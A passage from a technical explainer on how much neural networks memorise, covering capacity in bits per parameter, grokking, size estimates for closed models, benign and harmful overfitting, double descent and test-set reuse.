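
Morris and colleagues compare their result with the roughly 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated for synthetic facts. The facts appear in sentences, so a model uses some parameters for wording and for connecting a name with its attributes, but the estimate counts only the content of the facts. That probably explains part of the difference, but the studies also differ in how they train models and estimate the bits.

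Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the random-string procedure to labels and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. Each of their examples consisted of four random tokens followed by a random label, one of 115. Their models had between about 5,500 and 20,700 parameters. Several differences push the figure down:

- Only the label counts, at 6.8 bits per example. The model also has to tell thousands of random inputs apart, and the measure gives no credit for that.
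- The training settings work against memorising. They included a strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and *dropout*, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step.
- Training was shorter, with at most 5,000 passes over the data and an early stop when the loss stalled. In the random-string experiment, a set of 16,000 strings got about 125,000 passes.

Precision does not explain the gap, because Song and Ye used 32-bit parameters, which should have raised the figure slightly. They did not measure how much each setting reduces capacity, so we don't know how much of the gap each one explains.

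A figure in bits per parameter therefore describes a model together with the way it was trained, and Morris and colleagues define capacity as a property of the learning algorithm. Someone who needs the figure for a particular model would need to repeat the procedure with that model's own training settings, and the random data are easy to generate.

Capacity has to be measured in bits, whatever the settings. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can memorise $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters if the inputs are far enough apart. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a thousand parameters could be enough for a million labels. But each parameter then needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, so the total is again about $N$. The total can't be much lower, because $N$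 yes-or-no labels can occur in $2^N$ combinations, and a model needs at least $N$ bits to have a different setting for each. The two-parameter curve $a\sin(bx)$ similarly stores data in the digits of $b$. Kajitsuka and Sato construct their parameter values by hand, whereas the small gain from 32-bit parameters suggests that ordinary training makes little use of extra digits.

### What fits into an 8-billion-parameter model

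At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate take up around 7 terabytes on disk. That is almost 2,000 times as much as the model could store.

This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity experiment had only 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer, and was trained on the same strings many times, while large language models are trained on much of their text only a few times. The 7-terabyte figure is also doubtful. It allows less than half a byte per token, and plain text takes several bytes, so it must refer to some compressed form. The gap would be wider with raw text. It would also be wider if the model stored 2 bits per parameter, for a total of 2 gigabytes, or 0.785 bits, for a total of 0.8 gigabytes.

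By any of these estimates, the model can store only a tiny fraction of its training text word for word, and it has to handle the rest through patterns that many passages share.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Every bit a model saves in encoding random strings comes from memorisation, but with real text it can also save bits by learning something general. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training passage that states the value of $2^{100}$. A model that outputs the 31 digits may have memorised them or may be able to calculate them.

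To separate the two, they bring in a second model, the *reference model*, which stands for what anyone could predict from general knowledge of the language. The *unintended memorisation* of a passage $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

$$\text{unintended memorisation} = \log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\max\{p_{\text{ref}}(x),\,p(x)\}}$$

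The first term is the length of the passage in a code based on the reference model alone. The second is its length when the code uses whichever of the two models gives the passage the higher probability. Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage. A trained model that needs 150 bits has memorised 50 bits of the passage, and one that needs 230 has memorised none. Any other information about the passage in the trained model counts as generalisation.

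This measurement depends on how good the reference is. For random strings, the reference is the true distribution, which is known. For text, Morris and colleagues used either a model of the same size trained on the whole data set or an "oracle", the model with the lowest loss, which could be much larger. If the trained model has learned some structure that the reference has not, that structure counts as memorisation. A stronger reference reduces this error but can also hide real memorisation. The large reference model had trained on a collection that included the smaller model's training passages, so it may have memorised some of them, and the subtraction would then leave out the smaller model's memorisation of those passages. Results for text are therefore best read as comparisons against one fixed reference.

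Their text experiments used 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, with duplicates removed again after the pages were cut up. Memorisation, measured against the oracle, first rose as the training set grew, because the small model picked up information about its training passages that the oracle lacked. Once the data exceeded the model's capacity, memorisation fell and the loss on unseen text improved, a pattern related to double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest, only as a theory, that a model with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them.

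The passages that a 20-million-parameter model memorised most had the rarest words, which fits the earlier finding that networks memorise unusual examples. Although the training text was mostly English, 17 of the top 20 passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

A model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it. Models trained on a small dataset could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, but models trained on a large dataset completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so their successes came from generalisation. Testing for memorisation this way therefore requires running the same test on unseen text for comparison.

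### Spare room does not make a model memorise

A model can learn a general rule even when it has room to memorise its training data, as experiments on *grokking* show. Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a model reaches high accuracy on its training examples early and on test examples only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in 2022, for small networks that learned arithmetic.

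Song and Ye trained networks on division modulo a prime number $p$. Dividing $a$ by $b$ means finding the number whose product with $b$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $p$. With $p = 7$, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because $5 \times 2 = 10$ leaves remainder 3. A network can memorize the answers or learn the rule, but only the rule works for pairs outside the training set. Song and Ye used half of all pairs for training and the other half for testing.

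For $p = 113$ there are 6,328 training pairs. Each label takes 6.85 bits, so the labels hold about 43,300 bits in total, and at 0.785 bits per parameter a model with about 55,000 parameters could store them all. Capacity alone does not determine the model size at which grokking begins, because somewhat larger models still generalise with no lag between training and test accuracy. Test accuracy lagged in all ten runs of a model with about 138,000 parameters. For $p = 107$, a model with about 137,000 parameters could store its training labels 2.8 times over, yet it generalised without a lag in at least one of ten runs.

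Song and Ye explain this as a race between two learning times. The *memorising time* is the number of epochs, or passes over the data, that a model needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels with the same information content as the real ones. The *generalising time* is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on the division task. Over the sizes they measured, memorising time depends mainly on how full the model would be:

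$$\text{memorising time} \approx 12.1\, e^{11.1 f}, \qquad f = \frac{\text{bits in the labels}}{\text{capacity of the model}}$$

A model needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise the labels if they would fill half its capacity, and about 37 if they would fill a tenth. So a model with only a little spare capacity could memorise them, but so slowly that training finds the rule first.

Models fall into three regimes by size. The smallest fit neither the training pairs nor the test pairs. Medium-sized models learn the rule before they could memorise the labels, so they generalise immediately. As models get larger still, the time needed to memorise falls further than the time needed to generalise, so they memorise first and generalise later, which is called grokking.

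Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two times cross closely tracked the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), and predicted it better than capacity alone did. But grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing, and this offset changed with the training settings. Song and Ye scored training accuracy with dropout on, and scoring with it off made the measured memorising times two to fourteen times shorter. Some of the delays were also tiny, and the shortest among the ten runs at about 138,000 parameters and $p = 113$ was two epochs.

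Song and Ye's more surprising prediction, extrapolated from their fitted formulas, was that no model of any size would grok consistently, meaning in all ten runs, beyond a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). The training labels for $p = 199$ hold 3.5 times as many bits as those for $p = 113$, which slows memorising, while generalising becomes slightly faster according to the formulas. A larger model would memorise faster, but it would also generalise faster. Some sizes still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. At 199 they ran 19 sizes, from about 100,000 to 10 million parameters, ten times each. Of these 190 runs, 157 showed no delay, 30 showed a delay, and 3 were unresolved. If 0.785 bits per parameter still holds at 10 million parameters, the largest of these models could store the labels about 50 times over.

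These results come from small networks trained on arithmetic with settings that discourage memorising, so the numbers won't carry over to other tasks, but the comparison might. Someone who worries that a model is too large for its data can train it on shuffled labels with the same settings and count the epochs until it fits them. If that takes far longer than reaching good test accuracy on the real labels, the model is probably learning structure first, and its spare capacity is a weak reason to make it smaller. If the model fits the shuffled labels sooner, it may well memorise first, and test accuracy early in training can understate what it will eventually learn.

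### Estimating the size of closed models

Researchers can also estimate how many parameters a model has from how much it knows, which is useful because many developers do not publish the sizes of their models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses facts with no pattern behind them, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. A model has to store each of these facts separately, so the number of them it knows sets a minimum for its size.

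That minimum is tiny if taken literally. Li's test has 1,400 questions, and he estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits. At that rate, all the answers take 12,600 bits, which 3,500 parameters could hold. The method works only because the questions are a sample. A model that has stored many rare facts in the sample has presumably stored many others outside it. Estimating how much larger than the minimum such a model tends to be requires data from models whose size is public.

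Li therefore tested 93 such models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size, and the 90% band extended by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That band is probably too narrow, because only two of the models used for calibration have more than roughly a trillion parameters.

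Accuracy rises so slowly with model size that a five-point shift from any other cause changes the size estimate by a factor of two. Refusal distorts the estimate most, since a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that does not know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 72.6%, while its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. On one of the harder grades of question, the older model refused 15% of the time and the newer one 85%. Without accounting for refusals, the newer model would be estimated as more than twenty times smaller. Li treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

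The scoring and the choice of questions add further uncertainty. Li says an outside check by Sturb and LawrenceC showed that an earlier version was sensitive to its penalty for wrong answers. He has since dropped the penalty, but applying different penalties still changes some estimates by a factor of two or three. He also used six models' answers to sort the questions by difficulty, which inflates those models' scores. Five of the six are among the 93 models in the calibration.

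Trends across many models are more trustworthy than the estimate for any one model. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number in use, so the total is the better basis for estimating capacity. Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from no change, although small models improved quickly on reasoning tests in the same period. Better training therefore does not seem to have reduced the number of parameters needed to store isolated facts. If a model lacks such facts, using a larger one is a reasonable solution as long as the facts are in its training text.

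## Telling harmful overfitting from harmless

A model that has memorised its training labels may still predict well. Overfitting does harm if a model that fitted the training data less closely would have had a lower test error. The usual check compares training error with test error and treats a large gap as a warning, but the gap only measures how far training error understates the error on new examples. If model A gets 0% of its training examples and 6% of its test examples wrong, while model B gets 9% and 10% wrong, A is the better model despite its larger gap.

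The *excess error* is the part of the test error above the irreducible noise. The noise level is unknown in practice, but it is the same for all models tested on the same examples, so the difference between two models' test errors is, on average, the difference between their excess errors.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, showed that low training error is weak evidence that a network will generalize. They randomly relabelled all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Standard image networks still reached zero training error with unchanged training settings, but they classified only about 10% of the test images correctly, which is chance. With the true labels, the same kind of network also reached zero training error but classified more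 than 85% of the test images correctly.

Only the labels differed between the two cases. The network, its settings and its training error were the same, so the network's capacity can't explain why it generalised in one case and not the other. (Its more than one million parameters could store the labels at any of the bits-per-parameter figures above.) Explicit regularisation also explains little of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay and random cropping of the images, test accuracy on the true labels fell only from about 89% to about 86%.

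They also randomised only some of the labels. Training error stayed at zero throughout, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so fitting wrong labels did some harm in these runs.

### Double descent

In the classical account, test error falls as a model grows, reaches a minimum and then rises as variance comes to dominate the error. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, found that in several kinds of model test error peaked near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which a model can only just fit every training example. Beyond that size, test error fell again, a pattern they named *double descent*. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trace an early observation of it in linear regression to a 1989 paper by Vallet and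 colleagues.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found double descent in modern networks, both as the network grew and as training went on. The effect was stronger when more labels were wrong. In some settings, extra training examples raised the test error. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so the peak in test error moves to larger models, and a model that was past the peak can end up on it.

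Kubo and colleagues studied what a network fits as its test loss rises and falls. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, trained three fully connected networks of different sizes, and plotted the training loss separately for correctly and wrongly labelled images. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correct labels. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong ones, and its test loss rose. After that, its test loss fell again, although it now fitted the wrong labels well. The middle-sized network's test loss levelled off, and the smallest network's rose and didn't fall again, even though both trained for a million epochs, ten times as long as the largest.

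By the end of training, all three networks fitted both kinds of label about equally well, so training loss would not have shown which had recovered. Kubo and colleagues call the largest network's final state benign overfitting, but the usual definition is stricter and requires the excess error to approach zero. A second fall in test loss can stop above the first minimum, so the final test loss needs comparing with the lowest test loss from early in training.

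### Why the error peaks

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are $n = 100$ examples and $p$ features. The features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so they are *isotropic*, meaning that no direction varies more than any other. The squares of the true coefficients add up to 1, so always predicting zero has an excess error of 1. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.25.

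With fewer features than examples, ordinary least squares has a unique solution. With more, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the *minimum-norm* solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent that starts from zero also ends there. The average excess error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\quad (p\le n-2), \qquad\qquad \Big(1-\frac{n}{p}\Big)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\quad (p\ge n+2).$$

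Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) derive formulas of this kind in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*.

| Features | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 2.78 | 2.87 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Near the threshold, the damage comes from fitted noise. With 90 features and 100 examples, some weighted combination of the features varies only about a twentieth as much across the training examples as it does in new data. To fit a given amount of noise with that combination, least squares needs a coefficient twenty times as large as usual, which makes the resulting error on new examples twenty times as large. With 1,000 features, the training examples vary widely in every direction they cover, so small coefficients are enough to fit the noise.

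The 1,000-feature model absorbs the noise almost harmlessly, but it is a bad model. A hundred examples cover only 100 of the 1,000 directions, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in all the others, so on average it keeps a tenth of the signal. Its excess error of 0.93 is barely better than predicting zero. The second descent reaches its lowest point of about 0.75 near 200 features, after which the error climbs towards 1. Someone who tried only 110 and 1,000 features would conclude that more parameters help, although the 20-feature case is far better than either. (The comparison is a little unfair to the larger models, because each row spreads the same amount of signal over more features and is therefore a harder problem.)

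The formulas also reproduce the harm from extra data. With 110 features, the excess error is 0.76 for 50 examples, 2.87 for 100 and 0.31 for 200, so discarding half of the 100 examples would have improved the model. A penalty on large coefficients works better, but if discarding data improves a model, that is a good sign that the model is near its threshold.

### When weak features absorb the noise

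The 1,000-feature model lost the signal because all its features were equally strong. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) showed which patterns of feature strength let a minimum-norm model fit every noisy label and still approach the best possible error. The signal has to lie in a few strong directions, and the noise the model fits has to be spread across very many weak ones.

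To put numbers on this, one can use an approximation that Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, take from earlier work. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of feature $i$ and $\theta_i$ its true coefficient. Find the number $\kappa$ that solves

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} = n .$$

Each term is roughly the fraction of feature $i$'s coefficient that the model learns. Features with variance far above $\kappa$ are learned almost completely, those far below it hardly at all, and the fractions add up to the number of examples. The excess error is then about

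$$\frac{b+\sigma^2 v}{1-v}, \qquad b=\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i^2\Big(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\Big)^2, \qquad v=\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $b$ is the signal that the model misses, and $v$, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much the fitted noise increases the error. The approximation is less accurate near the peak. For the isotropic case with 110 features, it gives 2.6 instead of 2.9.

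The next comparison again uses 100 examples, with noise variance 0.25. Five features of variance 1 carry all the signal, and the other features are weak and unrelated to the label. All three models below fit the training labels exactly.

| Weak features | Variance of each | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | below 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.84 |
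| 150 | 0.0067 | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With 10,000 very weak features, the error is 0.016. Least squares on the five strong features alone, which would not fit the noise exactly, has an error of 0.013, so fitting all the noise adds only about 0.003 to the error.

The model can fit a training example with little effect on its predictions for new ones because each example has its own pattern of values across the 10,000 weak features, and any two patterns are nearly unrelated. Adding a small multiple of one training example's pattern to the model's coefficients can raise the prediction for that example by 0.5, while changing the prediction for a new example by only about 0.005.

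If the weak features are stronger, with variance 0.1, they can fit the labels with such small weights that the minimum-norm solution uses them for the signal too and gives the five useful features far too little weight. With only 150 weak features, the patterns overlap, so fitting noise on one example distorts predictions for others. Increasing the number to 10,000 while keeping their total variance at 1 removes the harm, so adding parameters helps here even though the new features contain no information about the label.

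Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, state the condition simply for this kind of problem. If there are $|S|$ signal features and $|N|$ noise-absorbing ones, each of variance $s^2$, benign overfitting requires

$$|S|\ll n \qquad\text{and}\qquad s^2|N| \ll n \ll |N| .$$

In the harmless case, $s^2|N|$ is 1, which is below 100, and $|N|$ is 10,000, which is above it. Their theorem assumes that the features are independent and have no extreme outliers, and that the signal lies entirely in the strong features. Bartlett and colleagues allow the weak features to have unequal variances and replace $|N|$ with an effective number, which is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. This number is small if a few weak features have much larger variances than the rest, however many weak features there are.

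Whether overfitting is harmful also depends on which exact fit training picks. In some settings, Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, leads to the exact fit whose largest coefficient is as small as possible. For that fit, Barzilai and Shamir's sufficient condition replaces $s^2|N|$ with $s^2|N|^2$, which is 10,000 in the harmless case above, so their guarantee no longer covers that case. For the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, they show that benign overfitting can fail altogether. When features are always $+s$ or $-s$, the excess error can grow with the logarithm of the number of examples. Earlier favourable results for this fit depended on normally distributed features.

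### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar and colleagues (2022) sorted exact fits to noisy data by how the excess error changes as the number of examples grows. Overfitting is *benign* if the excess error shrinks to zero, *tempered* if it settles at a positive constant, and *catastrophic* if it grows without limit. In the approximation above, the part due to noise is benign if $v$ goes to 0, tempered if $v$ settles between 0 and 1, and catastrophic if $v$ goes to 1. Copying the label of the nearest training example is a familiar tempered method. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical result that limits this method's error rate in classification to twice the best possible one.

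The classes describe how test error changes as the training set grows, so a single test error cannot identify them. An error of 0.1 might approach zero with more data or stay at 0.1. Comparing test errors after training on, for example, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 examples gives some evidence, provided none of the runs is near the interpolation threshold.

Inspecting the features is a less reliable substitute. Imanov and colleagues construct two sets of feature variances that become practically identical by the usual measures of distance between covariance matrices. Yet the extra error from fitting noise vanishes with one set and settles at about $0.17\sigma^2$ with the other. Small changes to very many weak directions cause the difference. Changing only $k$ directions moves $v$ by at most $3k/n$, however strong those directions become.

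### Data with few inputs

Weak features can absorb noise only if they far outnumber the examples. A model that predicts electricity use from temperature, humidity and the hour of day has three inputs, however many examples it is trained on. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that when the number of inputs is fixed in this way, fitting noisy labels exactly does harm that more data doesn't remove, provided the fitted function is close to the smoothest one that passes through the data.

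They measure smoothness with a Sobolev norm, which combines the size of a function with the size of its derivatives up to some order. Their theorem covers every exact fit whose norm is within a factor $\gamma$ of the smallest possible. Given enough examples, the excess error of these fits stays, with high probability, above a positive constant that does not depend on the number of examples.

A smooth function that fits a wrong label must also be wrong in a neighbourhood around that point. As the number of examples $n$ grows, each neighbourhood shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to $n$, so together the neighbourhoods still cover about the same share of the input space.

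The theorem assumes that the inputs fill a bounded region with no nearly empty or extremely crowded parts, that labels are noisy everywhere, that extreme labels are rare, and that the best predictor is smooth. It also covers only a limited range of smoothness. With three input variables and a norm based on squared derivatives, for example, it covers second-order derivatives but not third-order ones.

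A rougher function can escape this lower bound. In the same three-input case, the bound shrinks as $\gamma^{-6}$, so a function with twice the minimal norm has a bound 64 times lower. A function could follow the truth almost everywhere and jump to each noisy label in a spike too narrow for new examples to hit. Karhadkar and colleagues cite work in which exact fits of a related kind approach the best possible error. The theorem's constant is also unspecified, so the overfitting could be tempered and mild. For a model with few inputs, more data won't remove the harm of an exact, smooth fit, so weight decay or early stopping is worth trying.

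### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, give a different reason for concern. During training, a network learns to remove random noise added to real images. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The network estimates the *score*, the direction in which the density of noisy images increases fastest.

Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that such a network can't have a very low training loss and a low loss on new images unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. The argument begins with what a perfect fit would be. On the training loss, the best possible network computes the score of the training images plus noise, and following that score leads back to the training images. On new images, the best network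 computes the score of the true distribution plus noise. One network can be close to both only if the two distributions are close. At low noise levels, this requires enough training images to fill the space of possible images densely. Their bound is

$$n \;\ge\; \big(8\sqrt{d}\,\sigma_\delta\big)^{-d'/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an image, $d'$ the effective dimension of the data, and $\sigma_\delta$ the standard deviation of the noise at a low level that depends on how small the training loss is.

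The theorem holds for any network design. It assumes that the training loss gives low noise levels no more weight than high ones, that the data have finite variance, and that the dimension and the range of noise levels are large enough. Its constants are loose. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the bound exceeds one example only if $\sigma_\delta$ is below about 0.002, but common implementations stop at about 0.004 or higher. For small images, the theorem therefore gives the direction of the effect but no usable number, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

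Farghly and colleagues trained standard diffusion networks of different widths to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. Narrow networks produced poor images, medium ones produced good new images, and wide ones reproduced training images exactly. As width increased, the loss on new data fell and then rose, with no second descent. In a simpler comparison using random features, regression showed double descent but diffusion did not.

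Diffusion models generalise in practice partly because developers stop training before the network fits its data this closely, and partly because the network's output changes smoothly with the noise level. Someone training a diffusion model should therefore not expect a larger network or longer training to carry it past a peak. It is safer to stop when the loss on held-out images starts to rise, and to compare a sample of generated images with their nearest matches in the training set.

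### When good prediction needs bad training error

A model can predict well even if it fits its training data poorly. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) describe a setting where an exact fit predicts badly and every linear model that predicts well has a higher training error than a model that always outputs zero. They call this *benign misfitting*.

This happens even with a single training example. In a simple case, each input has one informative coordinate, the *spike*, with variance 100, and 1,000 *nuisance* coordinates, each with variance 1. The label is the spike coordinate divided by 10, so labels have variance 1 and always predicting zero gives a test error of 1. The training example has a spike coordinate of 10, a label of 1, and a nuisance part whose squared length is 1,000.

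One step of gradient descent from zero sets the coefficients to $\eta$ times the training example, where $\eta$ is the step size. On the training example itself, the spike contributes $100\eta$ to the prediction and the nuisance part contributes $1000\eta$. On a new example, the spike contributes $100\eta$ times the true label. The nuisance part contributes only a random amount with variance $1000\eta^2$, because the new example's nuisance values are unrelated to the old ones. Hence

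$$\text{training error}=(1100\eta-1)^2, \qquad \text{test error}=(100\eta-1)^2+1000\eta^2 .$$

Fitting the training label exactly requires a step of $\eta = 1/1100$. The spike then gets only an eleventh of the weight it needs, and the test error is 0.83. The best step is ten times larger, $\eta = 1/110$, which gives the spike ten elevenths of the right weight and lowers the test error to 0.09. But the prediction on the training example is then 10 instead of 1, a training error of 81.

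As with the 10,000 weak features of variance 0.1, an exact fit uses uninformative features to explain what the signal should explain. More examples help, but slowly. With 50,000 nuisance coordinates and the same spike, Ranade and Sahai's formulas give a test error of 0.70 for the exact fit to 100 examples. The best linear combination of the examples has a test error of 0.05 and a training error of 22. The exact fit needs around 500 examples to become useful, whereas the best combination needs only around five.

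Ordinary training can end up in this regime without anyone noticing. In the 100-example case, one pass of gradient descent with a large step size reaches a test error of about 0.07 and a training error of about 24. Developers usually record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, so that loss looks fine, as does the held-out loss. Developers see the large errors only if they run the finished model on its training set. A second pass through the same examples at this step size makes both errors worse, because each update multiplies the error on the example it uses by about −9.

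A model with low average test error can also be sensitive to input changes that don't affect the true label. In the one-example case, shifting an input's nuisance coordinates along the training example's pattern, typically by 0.1 each, moves the best model's prediction by 0.91.

The setting is highly stylised. The nuisance parts of different training examples are exactly perpendicular and equally long, every training label is 1, and there is no label noise. The training examples are fixed and the test examples are random. The result covers linear models built from the training examples, and Ranade and Sahai extend it to other linear models when nothing is known in advance about the direction of the spike. They note that a nonlinear method can avoid the large training error. In practice, a high training error is much more likely to come from a bug or underfitting, so it deserves investigation,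 but it is not by itself a reason to reject a model that does well on fresh data.

### What to plot and compare

The most useful plot is test error against model size, with enough sizes to locate the point where training error first reaches zero. Two sizes are too few, since both might lie on the same side of the peak in test error. For a network, test error against training time is also worth plotting, as is the final model's error on its training set.

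If some training labels are known to be wrong, the loss on those labels should be plotted separately, as in Kubo and colleagues' experiment. When that loss starts to fall, the model is starting to fit the noise. If test error doesn't rise then or later, the noise is doing little harm.

Test loss can also rise while test accuracy holds steady. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if it gives 0.001, the loss is 6.9, but either way the example counts as one error. When loss rises without a change in accuracy, the model has usually become overconfident. This harms people who rely on its probabilities, but not those who use only its top answer.

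Two interventions help separate fitted noise from lost signal. One is to add noise to the training labels, but not the test labels, and retrain. The other is to add a *ridge penalty*, the form that weight decay takes in linear regression. The table shows the effect of each in the isotropic example, using the penalty that works best on average.

| Features | Excess error | With noise variance doubled | With the best penalty |
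|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With 90 features, doubling the noise doubles the error, and a penalty removes most of that error, so the overfitting is harmful and curable. With 20 features, doubling the noise also doubles the error, but the error is so low that this hardly matters. With 1,000 features, neither the extra noise nor the penalty changes the error much, but comparing the model with one that always predicts zero shows that it has learned almost nothing. Testing only the effect of noise would have missed this, so every comparison should include a simple baseline.

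Small differences between models' test scores need careful interpretation. Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 test examples and disagree in correctness on 100 of them, with the first right on 60 and the second on 40. The first is ahead by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point, which is suggestive but weak evidence that it is better. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would give a larger standard error, often close to 2 points, because it ignores that both models were tested on the same examples.

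### Reusing the test set

All these comparisons make the test set a less independent check, because choosing a model by its test score lets the test examples influence the choice.

Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and someone scores each on 1,000 test examples. Each score has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 83%, with the extra 3 points due to luck. With 10,000 test examples, the excess would be about 1 point. The excess is smaller when the models make similar mistakes, as they usually do.

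Feeding test scores back into the model can do more damage than using them only to choose the best model. On a yes-or-no task with 1,000 test examples, 100 sets of coin-flip answers would each score close to 50%. If we reverse every answer in the sets that scored below half, then take a majority vote of all 100 sets on each example, the vote scores about 60% on the test set but is still useless on new examples. With 1,000 sets, it scores about 79% on the test set. This is the same mistake as adding up the strongest chance correlations in the hospital example, except that here each submission reveals only a single number about the test set.

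Reuse has done less damage to real test sets than this example might suggest. Researchers had used the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for years when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced new ones, built by following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse explained little of the drop. Comparisons between models can therefore stay useful even when their scores are too high.

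The usual protection is to split the data in three: a training set, a *validation set* for choosing model sizes, penalties and stopping times, and a test set for a single final measurement. The validation set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, so someone who makes hundreds of choices needs a larger one or has to replace it. If they change the model because of a disappointing test result, the test set has become validation data, and the next final measurement needs examples that no earlier decision has used.

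## Choosing model size and repetition when data are limited

The scaling law assumes that every token is new to the model, which is becoming harder to ensure. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the compute used for pre-training, the initial training on text, quadruples. The shortage is worse in specialised subjects and for developers who keep only high-quality text. Many developers therefore train on the same text for several epochs, which gives the model more chances to memorise each passage and makes harmful overfitting more likely.

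Suppose someone has 500 million unique tokens. A common rule based on the Chinchilla results is about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model of 25 million parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one epoch uses $7.5\times10^{16}$ operations. If the compute budget is $2\times10^{19}$ operations, more than 250 times as much, the rest can go into a larger model, more epochs, or several models whose predictions are averaged. Stronger weight decay and earlier stopping are also options, and they add almost no compute.

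### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the three-term scaling law to runs with a single epoch, then used it to predict longer runs as if every repeated token were new. The actual losses were higher than predicted. The gap grew with the number of epochs and the size of the model, and shrank with the amount of unique text. Their simplest correction is one extra term:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}} + P\cdot R\cdot\frac{N}{U}$$

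$R$ is the number of epochs after the first, so the penalty is zero for a single pass. $N/U$ is the number of parameters per unique token, which roughly measures how much room the model has to memorise its text. $P$ measures how badly a particular training setup overfits. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, they estimated $P$ at 0.023 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, about 1.44 bits.)

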